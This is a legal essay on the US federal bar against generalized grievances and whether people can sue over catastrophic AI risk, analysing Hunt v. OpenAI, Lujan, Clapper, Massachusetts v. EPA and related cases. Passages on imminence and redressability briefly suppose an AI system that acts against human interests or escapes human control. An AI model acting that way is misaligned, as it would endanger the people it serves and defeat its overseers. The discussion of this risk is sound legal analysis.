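# The generalized grievance bar and lawsuits over catastrophic AI risk

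## Standing and the rule against generalized grievances

A person who sues in United States federal court to prevent an AI catastrophe must first have standing, which is a plaintiff's entitlement to bring a claim in court. Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that advanced artificial intelligence causes mass death, permanent loss of human control or human extinction. This risk threatens everyone, and federal courts refuse to hear a "generalized grievance," a complaint that rests only on an interest the plaintiff shares with the whole public, such as the interest in having the law obeyed. A judge who finds no standing dismisses the suit without considering whether the claim is right. State courts follow their own rules, and even in federal court, some harms that a great many people suffer can support standing.

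### The three elements

Standing comes from Article III of the Constitution, which limits federal courts to deciding "Cases" and "Controversies". In *Food and Drug Administration v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), a case about an abortion drug, the Supreme Court traced this limit to 1793, when the justices turned down President George Washington's request for a legal opinion because federal courts do not give legal advice.

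The Supreme Court's *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992) gives the usual statement of the test for standing. The plaintiff must have an injury in fact, which is a harm that is concrete (real and not abstract), particularized (it affects the plaintiff "in a personal and individual way") and actual or imminent. The injury must be traceable to the defendant's conduct, and not to the independent choice of a third party who is not before the court. It must also be redressable, which means that a court order would be likely to remedy or reduce it.

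The plaintiff has to prove all of this, with stronger support at each stage of the case. In the complaint, general allegations may be enough. At summary judgment, when a judge decides whether a trial is needed, the plaintiff must produce sworn statements or other evidence of specific facts, and at trial the plaintiff must prove those facts if they are disputed. It also matters whether the plaintiff is the one being regulated. A person restrained by a regulation can nearly always challenge it, but standing is much harder to establish for someone who complains that the government has failed to restrain somebody else, because the injury then depends on what that other party decides to do. The law professor Cass Sunstein, in *What's Standing After Lujan* (1992), read the whole decision as depending on this distinction. A suit to make a federal agency restrain AI developers would be the harder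 kind.

### The cases

The line of cases begins with a taxpayer's challenge to the Maternity Act of 1921, which gave federal money to states that joined a program to reduce deaths among mothers and infants. Harriet Frothingham argued that Congress was meddling in a matter the Constitution leaves to the states, and that the spending would raise her taxes and so take her property without due process of law. The Supreme Court heard her case, *Frothingham v. Mellon*, together with a challenge from her home state, and rejected both for lack of jurisdiction in *Massachusetts v. Mellon* (1923). Justice George Sutherland wrote that her interest in the Treasury's money was "shared with millions of others" and too small to measure, and that if she could sue over this law, any taxpayer could sue over any spending law. A plaintiff had to show a direct injury of his own, not just a vague harm he suffered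 "in common with people generally." Sutherland combined two reasons, that Frothingham's loss was tiny and that everybody shared it, and later cases relied mostly on the second.

Half a century later, an association of current and former military reservists who opposed the Vietnam War sued the Secretary of Defense. At the time, 130 members of Congress also belonged to the reserves, although the Constitution's Incompatibility Clause forbids a member of Congress to hold another federal office. The plaintiffs argued that these legislators were open to pressure from the executive branch, which harmed every citizen and taxpayer. Two lower courts let them sue as citizens, but the Supreme Court reversed in *Schlesinger v. Reservists Committee to Stop the War* (1974). Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that whether any legislator had neglected his duties was speculation, and that the plaintiffs otherwise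 had only an abstract injury to the interest all citizens share in constitutional government. He saw a sign of this in the remedy they sought, which was to remove every member of Congress from the reserves, not just those whose commissions had influenced them.

The trial judge in that case had said that if these plaintiffs could not get a ruling, "as a practical matter no one can". In a reply that has endured, Burger wrote that the American system leaves many crucial decisions to politics, and that the assumption that nobody else could sue "is not a reason to find standing". Justice William O. Douglas, dissenting, thought the decision made the Pentagon immune from the protests of the citizens it answers to, who wanted only to have the Constitution enforced as written.

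Burger went further in *United States v. Richardson*, also from 1974. Richardson, a taxpayer, wanted to know what the Central Intelligence Agency spent. The Constitution requires a regular public account of public money, but a 1949 statute let the agency account for its spending on its director's certificate alone. Richardson's only alleged injury was that he could not obtain a document with the figures. The Supreme Court held that the effect on him was "plainly undifferentiated" from the effect on everyone else. Burger wrote that if nobody could therefore litigate the question, that supported the view that the Constitution had committed it to Congress and, in the end, to the voters. The alternative, in his view, was to supervise the government by lawsuit, in the manner of "an Athenian democracy or a New England town meeting".

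In *Lujan*, the Supreme Court considered whether Congress could change the outcome. The Endangered Species Act requires federal agencies to consult the Secretary of the Interior (or, for some species, of Commerce) before they fund anything likely to jeopardize a listed species. A 1986 rule limited this duty to projects in the United States or on the high seas. Defenders of Wildlife and other environmental groups sued, relying on two members to show injury. Joyce Kelly had visited the habitat of the Nile crocodile in Egypt, and Amy Skilbred had gone to Sri Lanka, where she saw no elephants or leopards but hoped to see them on a later trip. When asked when she would return, Skilbred said only that it would not be the next year. The Court held that such "some day" intentions did not amount to an imminent injury. It also rejected the theory that anyone who studies or works with a species anywhere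 on earth may sue over a threat to it. Justice Antonin Scalia observed that this theory would let an elephant keeper at the Bronx Zoo challenge a dam in Sri Lanka.

The groups also argued that Congress had given them the right to come to court, because the act allows "any person" to sue over a violation. Scalia answered with the fullest definition of the bar. He wrote that a plaintiff lacks standing if he claims only harm to "his and every citizen's interest in proper application of the Constitution and laws" and seeks relief that benefits him no more directly than it benefits the public at large. Congress, he added, cannot create standing by relabeling the public's interest as each citizen's private right. Six justices joined that part of the opinion.

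Scalia limited his closing words on the subject to suits "against the Government, at least", which might have left a gap for suits against private companies. The Court has since narrowed that gap in *Spokeo v. Robins*, a suit against an internet company. According to Justia's *Substantial Interest*, a commentary on Article III, the justices held that a bare violation of a statutory procedure is not an injury in fact either.

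The Supreme Court applied the bar in two later cases. In *Lance v. Coffman* (2007), four Colorado citizens argued that their state's highest court had violated the federal Constitution's Elections Clause by setting aside the legislature's map of congressional districts. The clause assigns the rules for congressional elections to state legislatures. The citizens alleged no injury other than the violation itself, and the justices ordered the case dismissed in a short unsigned opinion. *Hollingsworth v. Perry* (2013) applied the bar to people defending a law. California voters had passed Proposition 8, which defined marriage in the state constitution as between a man and a woman. After a federal trial court ruled against the measure, its official sponsors appealed. California law authorized them to argue for it, but as Justia recounts, they did so as private individuals whom the state did not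 control. Their appeal failed because they had only a generalized interest in the measure and no particular injury of their own.

### From self-restraint to constitutional limit

For most of this history, it was unclear whether the bar was prudential or constitutional. Judges impose prudential rules on themselves and may relax them, and Congress may remove them, but a constitutional limit binds both judges and Congress. The 1923 opinion supports either reading. In *Flast v. Cohen* (1968), the Court let taxpayers challenge federal spending on religious schools. According to *Frothingham v. Mellon* (2020), a history from the Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' research agency, Chief Justice Earl Warren did so by treating the older rule as self-restraint that the Constitution did not require. The 1974 cases leaned toward treating the bar as constitutional, and *Lujan* went further,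 though some opinions continued to describe it as prudential.

In *Lexmark International v. Static Control Components* (2014), a false-advertising dispute between two businesses, the Supreme Court discarded much of what it had called prudential standing. Scalia, writing for a unanimous Court, noted in a footnote that the bar on generalized grievances now belonged to Article III. The law review article *As Prudence Might Dictate* (2021) quotes a scholar who ranked the footnote among the most important in recent federal courts law. Mank, in *Prudential Standing Doctrine Abolished or Waiting for a Comeback*, suggests that a more liberal Court could bring prudential standing back in practice without overruling *Lexmark*. Unless that happens, judges have no discretion to waive the bar for a plaintiff whose cause seems urgent.

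The current wording comes from *Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine*. Four medical associations and several doctors who opposed abortion sued because the Food and Drug Administration had made the drug mifepristone easier to obtain. None of them prescribed or used it. The Supreme Court unanimously held that a plaintiff must have a "personal stake" in the dispute and cannot be a "mere bystander". Justice Brett Kavanaugh borrowed Scalia's question, "What's it to you?", and treated the bar on generalized grievances as part of the particularization requirement, under which an injury must affect the plaintiff individually "and not be a generalized grievance". In 1974, Burger had instead objected that such grievances were abstract. The two objections differ because a harm can be concrete and still fall on everybody.

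Kavanaugh also rejected an argument that advocacy groups had often used to establish standing. The associations pointed to the money and time they had spent on studies and petitions against the agency's decisions. Kavanaugh wrote that an organization that has suffered no concrete injury from the defendant's action "cannot spend its way into standing". In response to the suggestion that nobody might then be able to challenge the agency, he repeated Burger's answer from *Schlesinger* that this is not a reason to find standing.

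### The separation of powers

Defenders of the rule care most about who gets to decide questions that affect everyone. Scalia argued in a 1983 essay, nine years before *Lujan*, that courts should protect an individual whom the law burdens, however many others are in the same position. But when an agency fails to restrain someone else, he reasoned, the people harmed are typically the majority, who can use their votes. Vladeck (2016) summarizes the reasoning: elected officials could redress such "majoritarian harms" and would do so if the harms were important enough. The argument depends heavily on that prediction about politics. In *Lujan*, the Supreme Court also reasoned that letting every citizen sue over a failure to execute the law would transfer to judges the President's constitutional duty to "take Care that the Laws be faithfully executed".

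Justice Lewis Powell had made the democratic point more bluntly in his concurrence in *Richardson*. Federal judges serve for life and answer to no voters, he argued, so widening access to the courts shifts power from elected officials to judges. He noted that the Framers had repeatedly rejected a Council of Revision, in which judges would have reviewed every law before it took effect. That review would at least have been systematic, whereas citizen suits would produce uneven review whose quality depended on the skill and money of whoever sued.

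Defenders also make more modest arguments for the rule. They say that a plaintiff with a real injury brings concrete facts that show a judge what a ruling will do, and that the rule lets the people a policy harms most decide whether to challenge it. They also see value in delay. In *Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine*, the Supreme Court counted it as a benefit that federal courts reach some questions late and others never, because elected officials may settle them in the meantime.

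### The historical objection

Many scholars accept that courts need some limit of this kind but deny that the Constitution contains this one. Pushaw (2024), in *The Court Continues to Confuse Standing*, argues that injury in fact has no basis in Article III's language or history. On his account, a "Case" originally required a legal right asserted in a form the law prescribed, a claim that had arisen by chance rather than by design, and a legal question that called for a federal judge. Some early cases had no opposing party. The Court developed standing in the 1920s as a matter of discretion. Justice Felix Frankfurter, who joined the Court in 1939, argued in a series of separate opinions that the Constitution required standing, and by 1952 he had persuaded his colleagues. The test remained injury to a legal right until 1970, when a majority opinion by Justice Douglas introduced "injury in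 fact." Douglas dissented four years later when the Court denied the reservists standing.

Pushaw also complains that the test lets judges reach the result they want. In 1973 the Court allowed law students in Washington, D.C., to challenge an increase in railroad freight rates. The students argued that higher rates would discourage recycling, that industry would then extract more raw materials, and that the damage might reach the places where they enjoyed nature. But in 1992 two women who had visited Egypt and Sri Lanka lost because they had no definite plans to return.

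The justices have a fair reply on the text. The Supreme Court noted in *Lujan* that the Constitution does not define its terms, and that in ordinary speech a police inquiry is a "case" and a quarrel in Congress a "controversy". The words can limit courts only if they refer to a shared understanding of what courts are for. Chief Justice John Marshall had described that understanding in 1803, when he wrote that a court's province is "solely, to decide on the rights of individuals". The reply on history is stronger than Pushaw's story about Frankfurter suggests. In 1922, seventeen years before Frankfurter joined the Court, Justice Louis Brandeis threw out a citizen's challenge to the ratification of the Nineteenth Amendment in *Fairchild v. Hughes*, expressly under Article III. A year later the Supreme Court gave weight to the lack of any cited precedent for a suit like Frothingham's. That point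 is weaker than it sounds, because the Federal Judicial Center lists three earlier taxpayer suits, from 1899 to 1907, that the justices decided on the merits while leaving the question of standing open.

The older cases show that federal courts were turning away plaintiffs who sued merely as citizens well before anyone spoke of injury in fact. They give much less support to the modern test, under which a plaintiff can hold a right that Congress created, prove that the defendant violated it, and still lack standing. The distinction is of little use to litigants for now, because all nine justices joined a June 2024 opinion that calls standing a "bedrock constitutional requirement". Liberal and conservative justices disagree only about how to apply the three elements.

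## The case that federal courts must turn these suits away

In September 2025, a federal judge in Honolulu applied the three elements to a suit over AI safety. Tamlyn Hunt, a public policy lawyer and AI safety advocate who lives in Hawaii, had sued OpenAI and represented himself. He wrote in Scientific American's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT* that he had worked with state legislators for two years on proposals such as an Office of AI Safety, but that these efforts died early. The ruling against him best supports the view that federal courts must turn such suits away, although the bar on generalized grievances was only part of the court's reasoning.

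### Hunt v. OpenAI

Hunt brought five claims under state law: public nuisance (unreasonable interference with the public's rights), violation of Hawaii's public trust in natural resources, defective design, failure to warn and negligent design. Federal courts can hear state-law claims when the two sides come from different states. Hunt asked the judge to bar OpenAI from offering its products in Hawaii until it could demonstrate "comprehensive safety measures". In his article he called this a pause and listed conditions for ending it, such as OpenAI reforming its governance and restoring its promise to devote 20 percent of its resources to alignment and safety research.

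The U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed the complaint in *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* on September 17, 2025. The issue was whether Hunt could sue over the risks of AI. The judge accepted Hunt's factual allegations as true, as the rules require at that stage, and remarked that OpenAI did not appear to dispute that AI carries certain risks.

The judge began with injury in fact and found no present or imminent harm. She quoted eight of Hunt's allegations, all of them conditional, such as that professional jobs "could face significant disruption" and that AI systems "may misappropriate" Hawaiian cultural knowledge. These were possible future harms at the end of a long chain of events, and she found them too speculative. She also found them too "general or amorphous" to be concrete.

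None of the eight concerned anyone's death. Hunt had cited warnings from AI experts and OpenAI's leaders about extreme risks, but the harms he described for Hawaii were mainly to its economy, culture, infrastructure and politics. The judge therefore did not have to decide whether a person who plausibly alleges that AI is likely to kill him has an injury in fact.

The next requirement was particularization, which is where the bar on generalized grievances applies. Hunt had not shown how the risks would affect him differently from other residents of Hawaii. That is a demanding version of the test, since a harm can affect many people and still affect each of them personally.

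Hunt argued that his specialized knowledge of AI risk and his years of advocacy set him apart, and that Hawaii's highest court had repeatedly let people with technical expertise and a long involvement in a public issue sue. The judge answered that federal courts apply a stricter rule. She cited a 1988 appeals court decision that a plaintiff's "computer expertise" gave him no special right to sue, and a 1972 Supreme Court case that reached the same conclusion about environmental groups. In her view, that left only general moral and policy concerns about how companies develop AI and how governments regulate it.

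On redressability, the last step, OpenAI argued that Hunt had not alleged that it was the only company offering AI to the public, or that its competitors had adequate safeguards. Those competitors would still be in Hawaii if OpenAI left. Hunt replied that OpenAI dominated the market, and he cited *Massachusetts v. EPA*, a 2007 climate case, to argue that relief against a major contributor is enough. The judge distinguished that case because Congress had given the plaintiff there a procedural right, and she agreed with OpenAI that an order against one company would not solve the problems Hunt described. Her point is even stronger for catastrophic risk, because an AI system that escaped human control in another state would endanger Hawaii even if ChatGPT were unavailable there.

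The judge permanently dismissed the public trust claim because that doctrine binds the state and its agencies, and Hunt had sued a private company. She let him rewrite the other four claims because he "could conceivably plead" an injury that met the test. Hunt filed a new complaint and asked for an order against OpenAI. On October 9 the judge told the company to respond, according to Law360's *Judge Wants OpenAI's Response To Motion For Restraining Order* (2025). OpenAI answered that possible future harms are not injuries and that an order against it alone would not cure them, as Mealey's reported in *OpenAI Says Hawaii Man's Complaints About AI Not Grounds For Injunction* (2025). As far as is known, the court has not ruled on the request or the new complaint.

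### How close a harm must be

The judge relied on *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013) for imminence. Lawyers, journalists and human rights groups had challenged a 2008 law that expanded foreign surveillance. They worked with people abroad whom the government was likely to watch, and they feared that it would intercept their own calls and emails. The Supreme Court held, five to four, that a threatened injury must be "certainly impending" and that theirs was not. For the injury to occur, the government would have to target their contacts, use this law rather than another power, get approval from a special court, and succeed in intercepting communications that included the plaintiffs' own. The majority would not assume that all of this would happen, especially where the outcome depended on the choices of independent officials.

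An AI catastrophe would depend on a similar chain of events. A company must build a system far more capable than today's, the system must act against human interests or fall into the wrong hands, the company's safeguards must fail, and governments must fail to contain the result. People who worry about AI consider some of these steps likely, but a judge who follows *Clapper* asks whether the whole chain is close to certain, and the plaintiffs' own evidence usually shows that it is not. Morgan & Morgan's *Class Action Complaint* (2023), filed against OpenAI and Microsoft, cites a survey of more than 700 AI researchers, half of whom gave at least a 10 percent chance of human extinction or some similarly permanent loss of power from future AI. A 10 percent chance is appalling, but it is not close to certain, and the figure is not tied to any date.

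A footnote in the *Clapper* majority opinion conceded that the Court had sometimes accepted a "substantial risk" of harm. Judges in the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals region that includes Hawaii and California, also speak of a "credible threat". Plaintiffs who fear a rare disaster can lose even under these looser standards. In *Clean Air Council, et al. v. U.S. Environmental Protection Agency, et al* (June 2026), the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California dismissed a suit over hydrogen fluoride, a toxic chemical that some oil refineries use, because the plaintiffs had not alleged a credible threat that "a probabilistic harm will materialize". The judge let them try again.

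Some plaintiffs can pass the test even though the disaster they fear has not happened. According to Justia's summary of a 2024 case, the Ninth Circuit let three nonprofits challenge an exemption that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had granted, because the harm they alleged was potential but "non-speculative". A defendant in an AI suit will point out that reactors have melted down before and engineers can describe how, whereas nobody can point to an AI catastrophe that has already occurred.

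### Two privacy suits

The Hawaii judge also cited *Cousart v. OpenAI*, which she described as the dismissal of a complaint "about AI's risks to humanity". That description is misleading. *Cousart* was the class action in which the lawyers cited the extinction survey, and its 2023 complaint opened with the physicist Stephen Hawking's warning that AI could be the last event in human history. But its eleven claims concerned matters such as wiretapping, computer fraud, invasion of privacy and stolen property. The plaintiffs complained that OpenAI had taken personal information, including theirs, from the internet to train its products.

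By May 2024 the complaint had grown to 204 pages. Judge Vince Chhabria dismissed it in a two-page ruling, as Brittain (2024) reported in *OpenAI, Microsoft defeat US consumer-privacy lawsuit for now*. He wrote that its length and distracting asides made it nearly impossible to tell whether the legal claims had merit, and he allowed the plaintiffs to file a shorter one. In Brittain's account, the ruling was not based on standing. Chhabria wrote that the complaint contained "policy grievances that are not suitable for resolution by federal courts", and that the plaintiffs were "in a court of law, not a town hall meeting". The second remark recalls Chief Justice Burger's 1974 line about a New England town meeting. It shows how a federal judge may react to talk of human extinction in a complaint, but it is weak authority for saying that nobody has standing to raise the subject.

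In *Thele v. Google* (2026), two Google users alleged that the company had switched on its Gemini AI by default in Gmail, Chat and Meet, where it tracked their private communications. On July 7, Judge Noel Wise dismissed the suit for lack of standing. The plaintiffs had described financial, medical and other information that Gemini "could have" reached, but they did not identify any that it had used. "Most importantly, plaintiffs have not alleged that their own data has been impacted," she wrote, according to Reuters' *Google defeats consumer lawsuit over Gemini data tracking claims* (2026). She gave them 21 days to refile.

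Vivian Wen, a litigator at a firm that defends technology companies against such suits, reads the case broadly, as requiring plaintiffs to plausibly allege what an AI tool did, not just what it could do. If courts adopt that as a general rule, it would defeat any suit over extinction, because no plaintiff or court would be left after the event. But *Thele* does not go that far. The users alleged that tracking had already happened, so it was fair to ask whether it had. When they asked for an order to prevent future harm, Wise applied a different test, whether they faced a "real or immediate threat". She found none, partly because they could turn Gemini off, an option that people facing a catastrophe would not have.

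### The collider that might destroy the Earth

The closest precedent outside AI is a suit that Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner filed in March 2008, also in Honolulu, to stop the Large Hadron Collider. Physicists use the collider, a 27-kilometer ring near Geneva, to smash subatomic particles together. Sancho and Wagner alleged that the collisions might turn the planet into a "strangelet", create a small black hole into which the Earth would fall, or set off a runaway reaction through a particle called a magnetic monopole. The defendants included the US Department of Energy, the National Science Foundation and CERN, the European organization that built and runs the collider.

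The trial judge, Helen Gillmor, did not decide whether the plaintiffs had standing. In *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008), she looked for a federal statute that gave the court power over the dispute. The only candidate she found was the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires an environmental impact statement before any "major Federal action" that significantly affects the environment. The United States had paid $531 million of the collider's $5.84 billion cost, helped with 38 of its roughly 1,890 superconducting magnets, and sat on CERN's council as an observer without a vote. Gillmor concluded that this was not a major federal action and dismissed the case. Before suing, Hunt had asked Hawaii's legislators to write Europe's "precautionary principle" into law, the idea that one should act against a danger before it is proven. Gillmor rejected the plaintiffs' appeal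 to that principle because it was not part of American law.

Wagner appealed. Two years later, in *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal for lack of standing, a question Gillmor had not decided. The judges wrote that Wagner had at most alleged "potential adverse consequences", and that a speculative fear of future harm is not an injury in fact. Even with an injury, he would have failed the other two elements of standing. The judges found that the destruction of the Earth would be "in no way attributable" to the American government's failure to write an environmental report, and that a ruling against that government would not stop CERN, which the plaintiffs had never properly served with the suit. The three-page decision is not binding precedent.

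The judges did not mention generalized grievances. The harm Wagner alleged would have fallen on every human being, and they did not count that against him.

### What the bar adds

Of these rulings, only *Hunt* relies on the generalized grievance bar, and only as one of several reasons. Hunt would have lost without it, because his harms were conjectural and the remedy he sought would have left OpenAI's competitors in business. *Thele* is close, since Wise wanted to hear about the plaintiffs' own data, but she faulted them for not showing any harm to themselves, rather than for sharing a harm with the public.

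A plaintiff who satisfies one of these requirements may still fail another. A Honolulu translator who lost her job to ChatGPT would have a personal injury that had already happened. She could sue over the job, but not over the risk of a global catastrophe, because the remedy has to match the injury. If stronger evidence showed that disaster was plainly near, the imminence objection would weaken, leaving particularization as the main defense at the injury stage. A defendant would then have to argue that a person about to die has no personal stake because everyone else is about to die too. That argument is the weakest part of the case for dismissal, and none of these courts had to defend it.

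Better evidence of danger does not help a plaintiff show redressability. As long as several companies build comparable systems, an order against one of them leaves most of the risk in place. The plaintiff can sue them all, but a developer abroad might be as hard to bring before an American court as CERN was.

### Judges and disputed forecasts

OpenAI also invoked the political question doctrine, under which federal courts stay out of matters that the Constitution leaves to Congress or the President, whoever the plaintiff is. The company argued that a judge could not resolve Hunt's grievances without "subjectively balancing competing society-wide policy interests" (quoted in MLex, *OpenAI seeks to dismiss Hawaii lawsuit over safety commitments*, 2025). Hunt wrote in his article that he was not comfortable leaving such decisions to the current president or Congress, who had done nothing to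 regulate AI. In a supplemental brief filed in July 2025, he argued that Congress had just preserved the states' authority over AI and so removed the factual basis of OpenAI's constitutional defense (MLex, *Attorney alleging OpenAI abandoned safety efforts says US states can regulate AI*, 2025). The U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii left the question undecided in a footnote, because Hunt lacked standing anyway and a new complaint might make the argument moot.

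One objection is that judges are poor arbiters of contested predictions. Gillmor considered the plaintiffs' three theories of catastrophe, a review by CERN's safety group that found "no basis for any concerns", and a brief from three physicists, including the Nobel laureates Sheldon Glashow and Frank Wilczek. She wrote that the suit reflected a disagreement among scientists, and that Congress had not passed the environmental statute to let them argue it in federal court. The Atlantic Legal Foundation's *But the World Might Explode* called the suit an attempt at a "judicial veto of valuable research". The case is a good example for the critics, because the collider has run for years without harm and a cautious judge would have stopped it.

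Experts on AI disagree much more, and AI companies take different positions in different settings. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, signed a 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. But in its litigation with Elon Musk, OpenAI asked a court to exclude the testimony of Stuart Russell, a professor who has long given similar warnings, and called his views "speculative" and "alarmist", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI calls Stuart Russell a doomer in court*. A judge in a catastrophe case would have to decide which position to believe, with no record of past catastrophes to check the forecasts against.

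This part of the argument is weaker than its supporters would like. Judges often settle scientific disputes, such as those over drugs and chemicals, with the help of expert witnesses. A dispute between experts is normally a reason to hear evidence, but Hunt lost at a stage when the judge had to accept the facts he alleged.

The objection is more persuasive about remedies. If Hunt had won, the judge would have had to decide what counts as "comprehensive safety measures", whether safety research needed 20 percent of OpenAI's resources or only 10, and when the company had changed enough to return to Hawaii. She would have made those decisions for one company in one state, on a record that two parties had assembled. If Hunt had sued every developer to get around the redressability problem, the judge would have been writing something close to national AI policy. Legislators can hear from everyone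 affected, bind the whole industry at once and change the rules when the technology changes. Hunt's grievance was that they had not done so, and on the view Burger took in 1974, Hunt should have taken it to the voters.

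## The case that a danger to everyone can be a personal injury

The reservists and Richardson, whom Burger told to rely on politics, had suffered no personal loss. A person who fears that an AI system will kill her has a different complaint, because her death would be a concrete and personal harm even if everyone else died too. On this view, the bar on generalized grievances excludes abstract interests, so it does not exclude a concrete harm that many people share.

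### Shared harms

The Supreme Court took this position in *United States v. SCRAP* (1973), when it let Students Challenging Regulatory Agency Procedures (SCRAP), a group of five Washington law students, challenge a rise in railroad freight rates. The 2.5 percent surcharge applied to nearly all rail freight in the country, so any environmental damage would reach everyone who used the nation's scenery and "all who breathe its air". Justice Stewart wrote that courts should not deny standing "simply because many people suffer the same injury", since otherwise the most harmful government actions "could be questioned by nobody".

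Burger's answer to the reservists a year later is consistent with this, because Stewart was discussing people who had in fact been injured, and the reservists had not been.

Later justices treated *SCRAP* as an embarrassment because of its long causal chain. Justice Byron White, dissenting in part, had found the alleged harm to parks too remote from a rise in freight rates. In 1990 the Court said the case had reached "the very outer limit of the law". When Chief Justice John Roberts attacked it in 2007, he explained in a footnote that he objected to the causal chain, not to the passage about widely shared harm. Any AI developer's lawyers would quote Stewart's own warning that a complaint must be more than "an ingenious academic exercise in the conceivable".

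In *Federal Election Com'n v. Akins* (1998), a U.S. Supreme Court case, a group of voters wanted the Federal Election Commission to treat a lobbying organization, the American Israel Public Affairs Committee, as a "political committee". That would have required the organization to publish its donors and campaign spending. The commission refused and argued that the voters had only a generalized grievance because the whole electorate lacked the same information. Six justices disagreed. Justice Stephen Breyer wrote that the Court's language against generalized grievances "invariably appears" in cases where the harm is both widely shared and abstract, such as harm to the common concern that people obey the law. A concrete harm can support standing however many people suffer it. He found this "particularly obvious" for a mass tort, where many people suffer the same kind of legal injury.

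Scalia dissented, joined by two colleagues. He questioned why the Court had ever distinguished generalized grievances from particularized ones if only concreteness mattered. In his view, a grievance is generalized when the harm is "undifferentiated", as missing information is, because everyone lacks exactly the same thing. But he agreed with Breyer about the mass tort, because one victim has a burnt leg and another a burnt arm, and "even if both suffer burnt arms they are different arms".

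That concession helps an AI plaintiff more than Breyer's reasoning does, because Scalia was the bar's strictest modern defender. If two people's burnt arms are separate injuries, then each person's death is too, even if eight billion people die.

A defendant could still argue that the remedy makes the grievance a generalized one. Scalia's 1992 definition of a generalized grievance mentions relief that benefits the plaintiff no more directly than the public, and an order that prevented human extinction would benefit everybody alike. Roberts made a similar point about climate change in 2007, when he objected that the plaintiffs wanted "literally to change the atmosphere around the world". But Scalia's definition also requires that the plaintiff claim only a citizen's interest in lawful government, and someone who sues to save her own life claims much more than that. Courts also often issue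 orders that help people who never sued. For example, an order to stop a factory from polluting a river benefits everyone downstream.

### The coastline and the procedural right

The climate case that Roberts was criticizing is the best precedent for an AI lawsuit, although it depended on facts that an AI plaintiff may not have. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had refused to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. It argued that because these gases harm everyone, nobody could have standing to challenge its refusal. In *Massachusetts v. EPA*, the U.S. Supreme Court (2007) rejected that argument 5–4. The majority relied on Justice Anthony Kennedy's concurrence in *Lujan*, where he wrote that it does not matter how many people an action injures as long as it injures the plaintiff "in a concrete and personal way".

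Massachusetts met that condition as the owner of much of its coast, including about 53 parks, beaches and other reserves. According to affidavits that the EPA had not challenged, the sea had risen by 10 to 20 centimeters in the twentieth century and had begun to cover the state's land. The majority also gave Massachusetts "special solicitude" because it was a sovereign state, which no private plaintiff can claim.

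Roberts, writing for the four dissenters, thought the idea of global warming itself "seems inconsistent" with a requirement of particularized injury. He also attacked the evidence. One expert predicted that the sea would rise by 20 to 70 centimeters by 2100, but the computer program that mapped the threatened land had an average error of about 30 centimeters. Roberts wrote that accepting such a distant and rough forecast made the imminence requirement "utterly toothless".

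*Massachusetts* helps a plaintiff suing over AI risk a good deal with particularization, because her life is at least as personal a stake as the state's coastal land. It helps her much less with imminence, because the sea was already covering that land, whereas the harm to her life has not begun.

The state also had the advantage of a procedural right, which is a statutory right to have a decision made in a certain way. The Clean Air Act allowed Massachusetts to challenge the EPA's refusal to regulate, and a plaintiff with such a right does not have to meet the normal tests of imminence and redressability. The plaintiff needs to show only "some possibility" that a court order would lead the agency to reconsider. In the standard example, which Scalia gave in a footnote to *Lujan*, a person who lives next to the site of a proposed dam can sue over the government's failure to prepare an environmental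 study, even though the study might not stop the dam and the dam will take years to build.

Justia notes that a plaintiff who has lost a procedural right but has no concrete interest at stake still lacks standing. The U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii pointed out that Hunt had no procedural right to invoke.

### Whether a risk is an injury

Many people who fear an AI catastrophe think the chance of one is too high, even though it is not certain. Whether they can sue therefore depends on whether exposure to a risk counts as an injury, or only the catastrophe itself.

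A federal appeals court in Washington accepted a small risk as a personal injury in a case about methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer and so exposes people to more ultraviolet light. An international treaty had banned most uses, but the EPA allowed exemptions for some crops. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, sued, and its expert estimated that the exemptions for 2005 would cause more than 10 deaths, more than 2,000 nonfatal skin cancers and more than 700 cataracts.

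The judges at first dismissed the case. They converted the danger into an annual figure and called it trivial. By their arithmetic, even if the group's members were immortal, it would take about 12,000 years for the rule to kill one of them. The EPA's own expert then told the court that annual figures were not practical and that lifetime risk was the better measure. Judge Randolph (2006), in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency*, withdrew the first opinion and found standing. A person's lifetime chance of getting nonfatal skin cancer because of the rule was about 1 in 200,000 by the industry's estimate and 1 in 129,000 by the EPA's. Since the group had nearly half a million members, Randolph inferred that two to four of them would get cancer. (The group went on to lose on the merits.)

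This ruling does not make 1 in 200,000 a threshold. Randolph expressed no opinion on whether judges should use numbers, and he admitted that a claim of increased risk "does not fit comfortably" with the Supreme Court's description of an injury in fact. His court generally required a "substantial probability" of harm. NRDC had argued that any "scientifically demonstrable" increase in the threat of death or serious illness should be enough. Randolph noted that the appeals courts disagreed on this question, citing a Ninth Circuit decision that was more generous to plaintiffs, and he left it open.

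Three years later the Supreme Court took a harder line in a case about logging. Environmental groups had challenged a Forest Service rule that exempted small timber sales from the usual public notice and comment. They settled their dispute over one sale, at Burnt Ridge, so they needed to show that the rule threatened their members somewhere else. In *Summers et al. v. Earth Island Institute*, Justice Scalia (2009) wrote for a majority of five that the groups lacked standing. A "statistical probability" that the rule would hurt some members was not enough, and accepting it "would make a mockery of our prior cases", according to the ABA Journal's *Scalia Rejects Standing Based on Affidavit of Frequent Forest Visitor*. Mank, in *Summers v. Earth Island Institute*, explains that the groups failed because they could not prove the specific places and times at which members would suffer harm. The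 dissenters would have asked whether members faced a realistic threat of harm in the reasonably near future.

Randolph's inference about two to four unnamed members looks much like the reasoning that Scalia rejected. But a timber sale affects only the people who visit that forest, while a thinner ozone layer exposes everyone beneath it to more ultraviolet light. If the methyl bromide ruling is still good law, it must rest on the added risk to each individual. That reasoning would suit a plaintiff suing over AI risk, because she does not need to guess which members of a group a global catastrophe would kill.

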